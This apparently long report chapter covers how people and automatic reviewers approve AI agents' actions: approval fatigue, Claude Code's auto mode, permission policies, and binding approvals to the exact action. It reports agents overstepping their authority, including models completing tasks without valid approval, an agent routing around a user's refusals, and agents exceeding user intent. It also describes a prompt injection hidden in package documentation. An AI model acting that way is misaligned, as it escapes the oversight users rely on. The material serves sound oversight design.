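*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes simulation-in-the-loop collaboration, in which an agent at a decision point would show the user several possible futures and their likely consequences. In an example with illustrative figures, an agent planning a trip favours a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. The user sees that this carries a 30% risk of delay, that a later flight avoids the risk for another $50, and that a different airport is also possible. The designer has to choose how far ahead to look, how many futures to show and how detailed to make them, and increasing any of these gives the user more to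 take in. He and Lim built no system and ran no experiment. They acknowledge that a model may invent consequences, leave out important ones or be too optimistic.

That last risk is serious for approvals, because an invented preview can look just like a measured one. The survey *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) warns that a confidently wrong stand-in for the real environment can be worse than none. At the shop, a prediction could suggest what to check, but the report should label it as a prediction and never mix its figures with those from a dry run. A prediction is at least easy to abandon, because the harness can stop the model mid-sentence and delete the text, as long as the model has no access to tools while it predicts.

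### Finding the 14 open orders

Suppose 14 of the 1,200 customers have unshipped orders. They order by phone, so they haven't logged in for years and the agent's rule counts them as dormant. Whether a preview reveals them depends on what it reads and runs.

| Preview | What the shop runs | Does it reveal the 14? |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The deactivation tool, stopping before the save | Only if the tool checks for open orders |
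| Computed plan | A query that selects the accounts and adds up the balances | Only if the query reads the orders as well |
| Difference listing | A comparison of the records before and after | Only if closing an account changes its orders and the comparison includes them |
| Disposable copy | The real closing program on a copy of the database | Yes, if the copy includes the orders and closing an account cancels them or causes an error |
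| Model prediction | A model that describes what is likely to happen | It may warn that some customers could have open orders, but it can't count them without the data |

The difference listing is the easiest to misread. If deactivation changes only the account's status, the 14 orders stay the same and don't appear in the listing. The manager sees 1,200 account closures, but not that 14 of those customers are still waiting for parcels.

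Checking the assumptions directly is more dependable. Each proposal record lists "no open order" among its assumed facts, so the harness can look up all 1,200 customers in the live order system, without changing anything, and list those who do have an open order. That finds all 14, wherever the orders are stored. But it works only because somebody wrote the assumption down. Running the job on a copy can turn up problems that nobody listed, such as a forgotten program that cancels a gift card whenever an account closes. For a job of this size, it is worth doing both, starting with the lookup because it is quick.

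It would probably be better for the manager to change the rule so that any recent order counts as activity than to remove only the 14 accounts. Removing them would leave 1,186 accounts and 3,558 actions, but the 14 turned up because their orders are open today, and a phone customer whose parcel arrived last week would still be on the list. After the rule changes, the agent has to draft a new plan, and the harness deletes the old preview and runs a new one.

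## Asking for approval, and what reviewers catch

Once the manager has a preview of the 1,200 account closures, someone has to decide whether the job goes ahead. Many coding agents show a permission prompt, which the user clicks to approve or refuse. These prompts protect users only if they read them, and several studies from 2026 suggest that many people hardly do.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people have to approve one request after another. The largest body of data on it comes from a company blog post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so careful readers would approve nearly all of them too. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. Part of that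 gap must come from the type of question, since people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. Still, the gap shows that users of the same product can give considered answers when asked about something larger than a single command.

Many users also set up their agents to skip approval prompts, as in some of the file-damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any code in a programming language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

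For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee described giving up on reading requests when a deadline was three hours away. Most (77%) of the survey respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are volunteers describing their own behavior, so they probably pay less attention than they report.

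Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns from past clicks, because people may approve repeatedly out of tiredness or hurry. The shop's manager may approve forty refunds in a row and still want to review the forty-first before it goes through.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without a close look. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they review both. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after adjustment for how much they used agents.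 A one-time survey can't show why, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be sensible. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands unread, which is some support for showing a diff to the shop's manager.

### One planted command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The planted command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, its automatic reviewer, on the same commands.

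Anthropic published the totals and two of the four inner cells below. The other two follow by subtraction.

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automatic reviewer caught 89%. If a refusal from either had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so adding a person improves the result by about half a percentage point. People caught only 5% of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Whatever made those 116 commands hard for the model probably made them hard for people too.

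The testers' performance fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. A manager who approved the dormant-accounts job one action at a time would reach her fiftieth prompt on the seventeenth customer.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer as part of its product, and it published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. An outside vendor ran the sessions, which makes the figures more credible, but Anthropic commissioned the study and reported the results.

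The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and they might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Someone guarding a live customer database has more reason to read carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. The 13.6% is best read as a rate for people who click through prompts in the middle of other work, not as an estimate of how often a shop manager would spot a fault in a preview she had set aside fifteen minutes to read.

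The comparison covered only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the 89% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Anthropic also does not say whether the planted command appeared at a random point. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case some of the decline reflects that difference between testers rather than fatigue.

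Anthropic also studied real-world sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because every session had already been flagged, neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

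Willison (2026), whose weblog preserved Yue's posts, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But he objects that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims, especially about instructions that outsiders hide in what an agent reads. His example is a software package whose documentation tells the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the helper steals data. He doubts that any reviewer of commands could catch it. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment at the moment of approval.

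Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. This seems at odds with its headline figure of 13.6%, but the experiment didn't test how well somebody who knows the system reviews a few serious requests, which is a different task from answering a stream of prompts. The advice applies to the shop's job, which changes live accounts and moves money.

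### How an automatic reviewer decides

Claude Code's automatic reviewer combines fixed rules with a model, in steps that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out:

1. Fixed rules let through tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse through version control. The harness ignores any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
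2. For everything else, a model gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, under instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the verdict is to block, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning at length, and its second answer is final.
4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user.

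The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Withholding the explanations means the agent can't use them to argue for a bad decision, and withholding the results keeps out any instructions an outsider might have planted there. But the model also can't trace where a detail came from. In the shop, it would receive the manager's request to close dormant accounts and the call "refund £15 to customer 8841", but not the search result that shows whether customer 8841 is dormant. The call would look the same if the agent had made up the customer number, so the harness has to catch that error through its own lookup of the facts in the proposal record.

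The full process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, compared with 8.5% for the quick verdict alone. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's history. At the shop, the equivalent mistake would be to take "close the dormant accounts" as permission to write to their owners.

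Fifty-two cases give only a rough rate, but they came from real work, so they are harder to dismiss than planted commands. If the 0.4% rate carried over to the shop, about 14 of the 3,600 actions would be blocked needlessly. These blocks would probably cluster because refunds are much alike, and three in a row would halt the job.

### Rules written in advance

People who tire of approval prompts might do better to set permissions once, before the work begins. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, from a morning inbox to an airport trip. Eleven of the actions were necessary, and the other seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

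One group had to approve each action. In the second group, a model allowed the actions it classified as safe and sent the rest to the participant. Each person in the third group wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Participants | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
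|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model first, then the participant | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The participant's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The rules gave the weakest protection because people mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For reading private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", though "never" would not have blocked any necessary action. Participants also got 56 prompts about actions they had said before the task that the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

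Yan can't say why the rule-writers approved more. Perhaps a prompt feels safer when it comes from a rule they wrote themselves. The day was a simulation with no money at risk, and the four categories were coarse. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the rules group, though the earlier, fully randomised participants showed the same pattern. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group still differed significantly from the every-time group, but not from the model-first group.

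Combining automatic and human review can fail even when the automatic part catches everything. In the model-first group of Yan's study, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. Claude Code's automatic reviewer avoids this by refusing first and involving the user only if the agent asks or is blocked repeatedly. All three groups in Yan's study felt about equally in control, so a shop can't judge its approval step by how in control the manager feels.

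### When more requests catch less

If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, there should be a point past which extra requests make the system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked this out in a simulation. The simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan had rules and a model score 125 coding-agent actions for risk, then varied how risky an action had to be before the reviewer saw it. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of the actions let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the figures were 39% for full review and 22%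 at the best setting.

The simulation involved no human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The curve is also optimistic, since it starts from a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% at their freshest. The simulation is a reason to count how many requests a manager receives, but it can't show how many they should receive.

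Turan's work also shows how much judgments of risk can vary. A model playing three reviewers (one cautious, one pragmatic, one strict about rules) labelled the same 125 actions. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer marked 87 actions as safe, while the cautious one marked 45. The shop should therefore write down which actions need a person's approval rather than leave that decision to whoever is on duty.

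### From approving to watching

Experienced users seem to have moved away from approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

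Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, covering the same study, wrote less favourably in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Four more interruptions per hundred turns are few compared with the approvals that disappeared. Anthropic lists other possible explanations: experienced users may take on harder tasks, new users start with approvals switched on, and software is unusually easy to check. An interruption rate also doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moment.

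On the most complex tasks, Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more often than people interrupted it and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. But when Anthropic used a model to sort 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping, only 11% were requests for approval before an action. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. An agent that asks good questions about a task may still not ask for approval before an action such as sending an email.

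When people watch an agent instead of approving its actions, the stop control has to replace the approval gate, and the reasons people give for interrupting suggest what it needs. The most common reason in Anthropic's sample was to supply missing context or a correction (32%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they step in when the agent has misunderstood the task, and only 34% when it is about to run a risky command. Most of these people want to redirect the work. If the only button is "cancel", they must either discard the work or let it continue while they type, so the interface should also offer a pause button and a way to revise.

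The control also has to work in the middle of a turn. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, and a stop that waits for the turn to end is useless in turns that long. The person watching also needs a practical way to follow what the agent is doing. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% of respondents sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. A running count of accounts closed and pounds refunded, shown against the totals she approved, would help the shop's manager more.

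Even then she will be late. If the agent closes an account every two seconds and she needs thirty seconds to notice a problem and press the button, fifteen more accounts will close first. So watching is a reasonable substitute for approval only where the shop can reverse the effects.

Anthropic argues that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its later experiment with the testers does support the case against approving everything. The evidence for monitoring is weaker, because none of these studies planted a dangerous action in front of people watching an agent and measured how many of them stopped it in time.

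### Choosing between a rule, an automatic reviewer and a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes checking every action against a list of forbidden actions, then against a list of permitted ones, and sending whatever is left to a person. It sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would cause. Given how much people miss, it makes sense to put more automatic checks ahead of the person. For each type of action, the shop can work through these steps in order:

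1. **Forbid what the job never needs.** Closing dormant accounts doesn't require deleting them, so a fixed rule refuses every deletion. Neither the agent nor the automatic reviewer can override it.
2. **Let a program check whatever a program can check.** A refund must equal the recorded balance and the account must have no open order. A model or a tired manager would do this less reliably.
3. **Allow what changes nothing or can be restored exactly.** Lookups run freely. Deactivations run if the account is in an approved batch and passes the checks. Such rules should name one tool and one kind of target.
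4. **Give the automatic reviewer the questions of fit.** For an ordinary refund, it judges whether the action belongs to the job that the manager approved. If it blocks one, the harness holds that refund and the emails for its batch, and the manager later sees the held refunds together with the reasons. Three blocks in a row pause the job.
5. **Keep a person for irreversible, large or unusual actions.** The automatic reviewer can look first, but at this level it may only refuse. Its approval must not stand in for the manager's.
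6. **Count what reaches the person.** If the total is high, change the job before blaming the reviewer.

The last step exposes a problem with batches of 20 accounts. They require the manager to approve 60 releases, and the testers' rate had dropped to 5% by 50 prompts. That figure may not apply to releases, because each has a two-minute preview and the testers saw one-line commands, but it would be unwise to rely on that. Batches of 40 would halve the number of releases but expose 40 accounts to each mistake. The shop could also spread the work over several days or split it between two managers.

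A refusal needs a defined scope too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the manager refuses to release the emails, she should be able to choose between "not this wording" and "do not contact these customers by any means".

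### When nobody answers

The manager may be in a meeting when the request arrives. If an action needs her approval and she doesn't answer, her silence should count as a refusal. The harness sends a reminder, then passes the request to a named deputy, and if neither responds, the request lapses at its expiry time. Meanwhile, the agent can work on anything that doesn't depend on the answer, but it can't approve the request itself or try to get the same result with a different tool.

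Yan suggests the opposite default for reversible actions, which would go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels them. Yan didn't test the idea. It could suit a deactivation while the manager is at her screen, but if she doesn't cancel, the harness can't tell whether she is content with the action or has gone home. Refunds and emails should never run on a countdown.

Products also need a rule for unattended runs. Anthropic says that when Claude Code runs unattended and reaches its limit of blocked actions, the harness ends the process. That is safe for a coding task whose changes are still in a folder, but ending the shop's process partway through a batch could leave customers locked out with their money still in the account.

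So the harness should ask its questions where waiting does no harm. The manager releases each batch before it starts, and that release covers the emails if the refund checks pass. If she doesn't answer, the next 20 accounts stay open. The harness should ask a question mid-batch only when a check fails or the reviewer blocks something, and the original plan should specify what happens if nobody answers. For example, at 5 PM the harness might reactivate every account in that batch for which no refund has been attempted, and leave the others for the manager in the morning.

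## Tying the approval to the action that runs

Suppose the manager approves a batch of 20 account closures at 10:05. Customer 8841, whose account is in the batch, phones in an order at 10:30, and the harness reaches that account at 10:40. The approval was sound when the manager gave it, but acting on it now would close the account of someone waiting for a parcel. Approval binding is meant to prevent this by limiting each approval to the exact action, target and conditions the reviewer saw.

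### How a sound approval goes wrong

A change in the outside world, such as the new order, is one of several ways this can happen. In the same batch:

- The arguments could change. The manager approved a refund of £15, but the agent revises its plan and the call that runs refunds £50.
- The target could change. She approved a trial on the payment provider's test system, and a colleague then points the tool at the live one.
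- The agent could reuse the approval. It treats her release of batch 1 as covering batch 2, or a restart runs batch 1 again.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security notices about approval flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In five cases, something changed after the user approved, such as the contents of a script. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running an approved command in a different folder. Rechecking the facts before acting would not have helped in those 12, because the approval didn't fully specify the action. The sample contains only failures of this kind, and 13 of the 17 come from OpenClaw, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

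Toolkits for building agents often allow a call to be changed after the user approves it. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested whether eight approval mechanisms ran only what the user had approved. Three did. Four let other software alter the call between approval and execution, and the eighth resisted this unless the software could write to its stored session.

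### Binding step by step

1. The harness builds the request from the stored call, using the proposal record's own fields. If the agent's explanation appears at all, it goes in a separate box marked as unverified.
2. The harness computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the underlying data changes. It covers the tool, the exact arguments, the target system, the agent and job that made the request, and the conditions that have to hold. The harness writes these in a fixed order and format, so that the same action always produces the same digest.
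3. When the manager approves, the harness stores the digest with an expiry time and marks the approval as unused.
4. Immediately before the commit point, the harness reads the conditions again from the live systems and recomputes the digest.
5. If the digests match, and the approval is still current and unused, the harness marks it as used and runs the stored call. It never runs a fresh copy supplied by the agent.
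6. If anything differs, the harness runs nothing. It either refuses the action or sends the manager a new request that shows the difference.

Customer 8841 had 0 open orders at 10:02 and 1 at 10:40, so the digests differ. Comparing digests shows only that something changed, so the harness should also keep the original fields and show the manager "open orders: was 0, now 1".

When one approval covers several actions, the conditions for each action must account for the actions before it. The refund requires an inactive account, but the account is still active when the manager releases the batch. The harness therefore has to record the account state it expects when the refund runs, or its own first action will void the approval for the refund.

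### Checking and acting as one operation

A customer can still place an order in the two seconds between a check and the refund. Within one database, the harness can put the check and the change in the same transaction. That is harder when one system holds the approval and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation, a short-lived permit for one exact effect. The approval system issues it, and the system that makes the change uses it up in the same operation. In tests, this design added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

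If the manager withdraws her approval, a reservation already issued may stay valid until it expires, so it should last for seconds rather than hours. The design in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) voids outstanding reservations whenever the rules or the relevant facts change. It also handles retries by returning the original receipt for an exact repeat and refusing a different request that uses the same label.

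A commercial payment provider is unlikely to accept the shop's reservations, so the final check belongs in the shop's own refund tool, the last program the shop controls before the money leaves. Deactivating the account first also helps, provided the staff who take phone orders can see that it is inactive.

A checker that tests each fact separately can pass an action that nobody currently authorises. Suppose the manager approves a £15 refund, the balance rises to £40, and she approves £40 but then withdraws that second approval. The checker might look for a live approval and find the one for £15, then look for an approval that matches the current balance and find the one for £40. Both checks would pass, even though the £40 approval has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro requires all the evidence to come from one complete approval, and a single digest over all the fields has the same effect.

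### Showing the reviewer the real action

Binding protects the manager only if the request she reads describes the action that the digest covers. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built such a request for agents that operate a web browser. On a web page, the label on a button need not match what the button does, so their system ignores the label. It works as follows:

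1. Before the agent submits anything, the system reads the form itself: the address it will go to, the recipient, the amount and any attached file.
2. It flags a recipient or amount that the user never mentioned, and any submission during a task that should only involve reading.
3. It shows these details on a card in the browser's own frame, where the web page can't alter them. The default answer is "deny".
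4. If the user approves, it compares the recipient and amount in the outgoing request with those on the card. If either differs, it aborts and shows the card again.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 of them harmful. Without any approval step, the harmful action went through in 78% of trials. A conventional prompt based on the button's label reduced this only to 72%, and the card reduced it to 0%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with the card (78%) as without it (80%).

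The approver in these trials was a program that refused everything the card flagged. The zero therefore shows that the flags and the final comparison caught every harmful action, but it doesn't show that people would. Pages that change after approval have yet to be tested systematically. The final comparison is also too narrow for the shop. It would catch a refund that changed from £15 to £50 but miss a new order, because the order doesn't appear on the refund form.

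Kodathala and colleagues tie the approval to every argument in the agent's call. They took the idea partly from European payment rules, under which a payer's code is valid only for the amount and payee shown. Their system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), runs on a separate computer that the agent can't reach. It converts the call into a standard description and sends the user's phone a card made from it. The phone signs a digest of the call with a passkey, a cryptographic key that stays on the device. ASU then runs the stored call. If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, nothing runs.

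The evaluation separates the benefit of binding from the benefit of an accurate card. In simulated runs where the arguments changed after approval or someone reused the approval, the wrong action always ran when the approval wasn't tied to an action, and never ran under ASU. This result follows almost directly from the design. The results for the card are less predictable because they depend on who reads it.

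| Approver | Measure | Agent's own description | Card built from the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, compares every detail | Harmful actions that ran | 54% | 3% |
| Simulated, believes the agent's text | Harmful actions that ran | 54% | 54%, or 5% with the agent's text removed |
| 15 language models | Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| 15 language models | Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

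Most of the needless refusals came from a flaw in the test. Kodathala and colleagues had used placeholders for the message bodies to avoid real content, and the models objected to sending them. Without those cases, the rate of needless refusals would have been about 2%. The shop could easily make the same mistake by showing the manager "closure email, template 3" instead of the message that customer 8841 will receive.

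Using a phone instead of a trusted card on the agent's own computer made no measurable difference, but no test tampered with that computer's display. The phone's signature does let an outsider verify later what the user approved.

No people took part in either evaluation. Anthropic's testers saw the text of a dangerous command and usually approved it anyway, so an accurate card gives careful readers the right information but doesn't necessarily stop others from approving dangerous commands.

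### What counts as a material change

The digest can detect changes only in what it covers, and covering the program file alone is often not enough. Suppose the manager approves `close_accounts.py`, which reads the dormancy period from a settings file and the wording of the email from a template. If a colleague then changes the period from three years to one, the program's digest stays the same, but the program will close many more customers' accounts.

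Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often, in ordinary software development, the files a run reads change while the approved file stays the same. He took 20 public projects, each with a file that someone might be asked to approve, and worked out which other files a run would read. Of the projects' 5,251 commits, 542 changed at least one file that the run reads, and 296 of those (55%) left the approved file untouched. One project accounts for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 44%.

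The same history shows the cost of each kind of binding for an approval that is meant to last.

| What the approval covers | Commits that void it, of 5,251 | Relevant commits it misses, of 542 |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the command | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| Every file the run reads | 542 | 0 |
| The whole project | 5,251 | 0 |

Covering every file that the run reads is the best of these options for a lasting approval, but about one commit in ten then requires a new request. For a single run, freezing the whole project and running exactly that version is simpler.

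Somebody still has to list the files, and the agent can't be trusted to do it. Hossen asked two coding agents for approval records covering everything a run would read. The agents included every required file in 59 of 62 records. But two records for a Terraform job left out all 42 Terraform files, and nothing in those records showed that they were missing. The agents computed the digests correctly in nearly every case, so a correct digest is no evidence that the list is complete. Hossen recommends that the gate compute the digest itself and take the list from something it can check, such as Terraform's saved plan, a list that the project maintains and reviews, or a rule that covers whole folders.

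Hossen's measurements stop at the project's files, and the shop also depends on live data. It could sort changes like this:

| Change after approval | Response |
|---|---|
| The customer logs in or places an order | Leave the account open and report it |
| The balance rises from £15 to £40 | Ask again about this customer |
| The customer's email address changes | Ask again before sending the email |
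| The dormancy rule, closing program or email template changes | Void every remaining approval and run a new preview |
| The refund tool points to a different payment account | Void every remaining approval |
| The customer's phone number changes, or another customer's record does | Carry on |

### Binding too tightly or too loosely

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) proposes measuring both kinds of error together. The invalid-commit rate is the share of actions that go ahead even though the current facts no longer permit them. Valid retention is the share of still-permitted actions that go ahead. A gate that refuses everything scores zero on both, so neither figure means much alone.

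Suppose 6 of the 1,200 customers place orders after the manager approves. If her approval covers only the command, the harness closes all 1,200 accounts, so the invalid-commit rate and valid retention are both 100%. If it covers the exact state of the whole customer database, the first order voids the whole approval and the job stops. If it covers the facts about each customer separately, the harness skips the 6 and closes the other 1,194.

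For the same reason, each record in a batch should have its own digest. If one customer then places an order, only that customer is removed from the batch, and the manager's decision about the other 19 stays in force. Otherwise she would have to release the same batch repeatedly, which would cause approval fatigue. The shop should also record conditions only as precisely as the decision requires. "No login for three years" is better than the customer's full activity log, which a marketing program might update.

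A looser option is a standing permission for similar actions. ASU lets a user tick "allow similar" on a card, after which only the amount and free text may vary, within limits, while the recipient stays fixed. The permission also expires and has a maximum number of uses. In the simulations, this option reduced the rate at which the agent reached a different recipient from 20% to 0% for an approver who occasionally missed a detail. For a careless approver, the rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved the later uses. An "allow similar" permission for customer 8841's refund would not cover customer 8842, so the batch needs an explicit list of customers.

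Strict defaults can make bulk work impossible. ASU's default settings require a new approval if a user's agent makes more than five changes or spends more than $200 in ten minutes. The dormant-accounts job would exceed that limit at its sixth action. The shop would have to raise the limit for this job, preferably to the totals the manager approved in the plan.

### How long an approval stays valid

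Each proposal record has an expiry time, but it is hard to know how long to allow. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied "verdict staleness", where an approval is correct when the reviewer checks the action but wrong by the time it runs. They used five simulators of systems that adapt to changing conditions, including a sensor network, an online marketplace and a service that assigns jobs to computers. They took actions that a fixed rule had approved and applied the same rule again to data from eight simulator steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals were no longer valid, depending on the system.

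Those steps don't correspond to any fixed amount of time, so the shop can't use the figures to decide how many minutes to allow. The figures do suggest that one expiry time won't suit every kind of action. Across all proposed actions, including those the rule had first refused, nearly half of the sensor network's verdicts had changed after one step, and that share changed little afterwards. In the marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight.

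Shraga and colleagues therefore estimate a separate lifetime for each approval:

δ = min(δ_max, max(*m*, 0) / max(*v*, ε))

Here *m* is the distance between the current value and the limit, *v* is how much the value has recently been changing per step, and δ_max is the maximum lifetime of an approval. The small number ε keeps the lifetime finite when the value isn't changing. For example, if the manager has set a limit of £20,000 on refunds, and the total is £18,000 and has been rising by £250 an hour, the approval should last about eight hours.

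With this gate, the share of approvals that had become invalid fell to between 0% and 1.8%. Shraga and colleagues measured the gate's effect on performance only in the sensor network, which performed as well with the gate as without it, and noticeably worse with a fixed deadline. But the estimate fails when a value jumps, and many of the shop's conditions can only jump. A customer either has an open order or doesn't, and nothing in a quiet account predicts a phone call. The harness has to check those conditions again just before it acts.

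Shraga and colleagues also propose a "freshness contract", under which each approval records the action and facts that the reviewer checked, when the system read those facts, when the approval expires or needs rechecking, and what to do if it lapses. An approval's age is measured from when the system read the facts. If the harness read the balance at 10:02 and the manager approved the action at 10:17, her approval was already 15 minutes old.

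### Resuming after a pause

A pause of hours or days makes all of these changes more likely. Suppose the manager pauses the job on Friday evening, between batches, with 400 accounts closed. By Monday, some of the remaining 800 customers may have placed orders, a colleague may have edited the email template, and other staff may have spent the month's refund budget. The harness should treat Friday's approvals as expired, even if they were set to last longer.

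*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes two ways to keep an approval meaningful while work waits. The system can check everything again when the work resumes, or it can reserve what the action needs. In the paper's example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, and a request for 1 more is waiting for a person to approve it. If the system hasn't reserved the last credit, another request can spend it in the meantime, and the system must then refuse the first request when the approval arrives.

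Peng and Wu tested the general problem with 256 competing requests and a budget for 50. A system that checked the budget and then acted in a separate step let through about 79 requests, while systems that checked and spent in a single step let through exactly 50.

The shop could reserve money for the paused refunds, but other customers might then have to wait for theirs. It can't sensibly keep the 800 accounts inactive, because that would mean blocking those customers from ordering all weekend. So the harness has to recheck the accounts on Monday even if the money is reserved. The manager should also know that a request she has approved may still fail this check. A status such as "approved, subject to recheck" would be more accurate than "approved".

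When the job resumes, the harness should:

1. Read the current rules, programs and templates, and return to the preview step if any of them has changed.
2. Look up the remaining 800 customers again and take out those who no longer qualify.
3. Show the manager what has changed since Friday, with the new totals.
4. Ask her to release the next batch, and check each action again before it runs.

The harness can't leave this to the agent, which may still be working from the approval it read on Friday. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which the approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through, and told them to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. When nobody told the agents about the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. The agents had no way to see some of these changes, but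 they often missed ones that their tools could have revealed. With a timely notice, the counts fell to 1 and 0. Two smaller models still went ahead in 10 and 15 runs, though in some of those runs the agent had sent the request before the notice could arrive.

On Monday, the harness should show the agent which customers have placed orders, and still block it from closing their accounts.

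## Making pause, reject and cancel take effect

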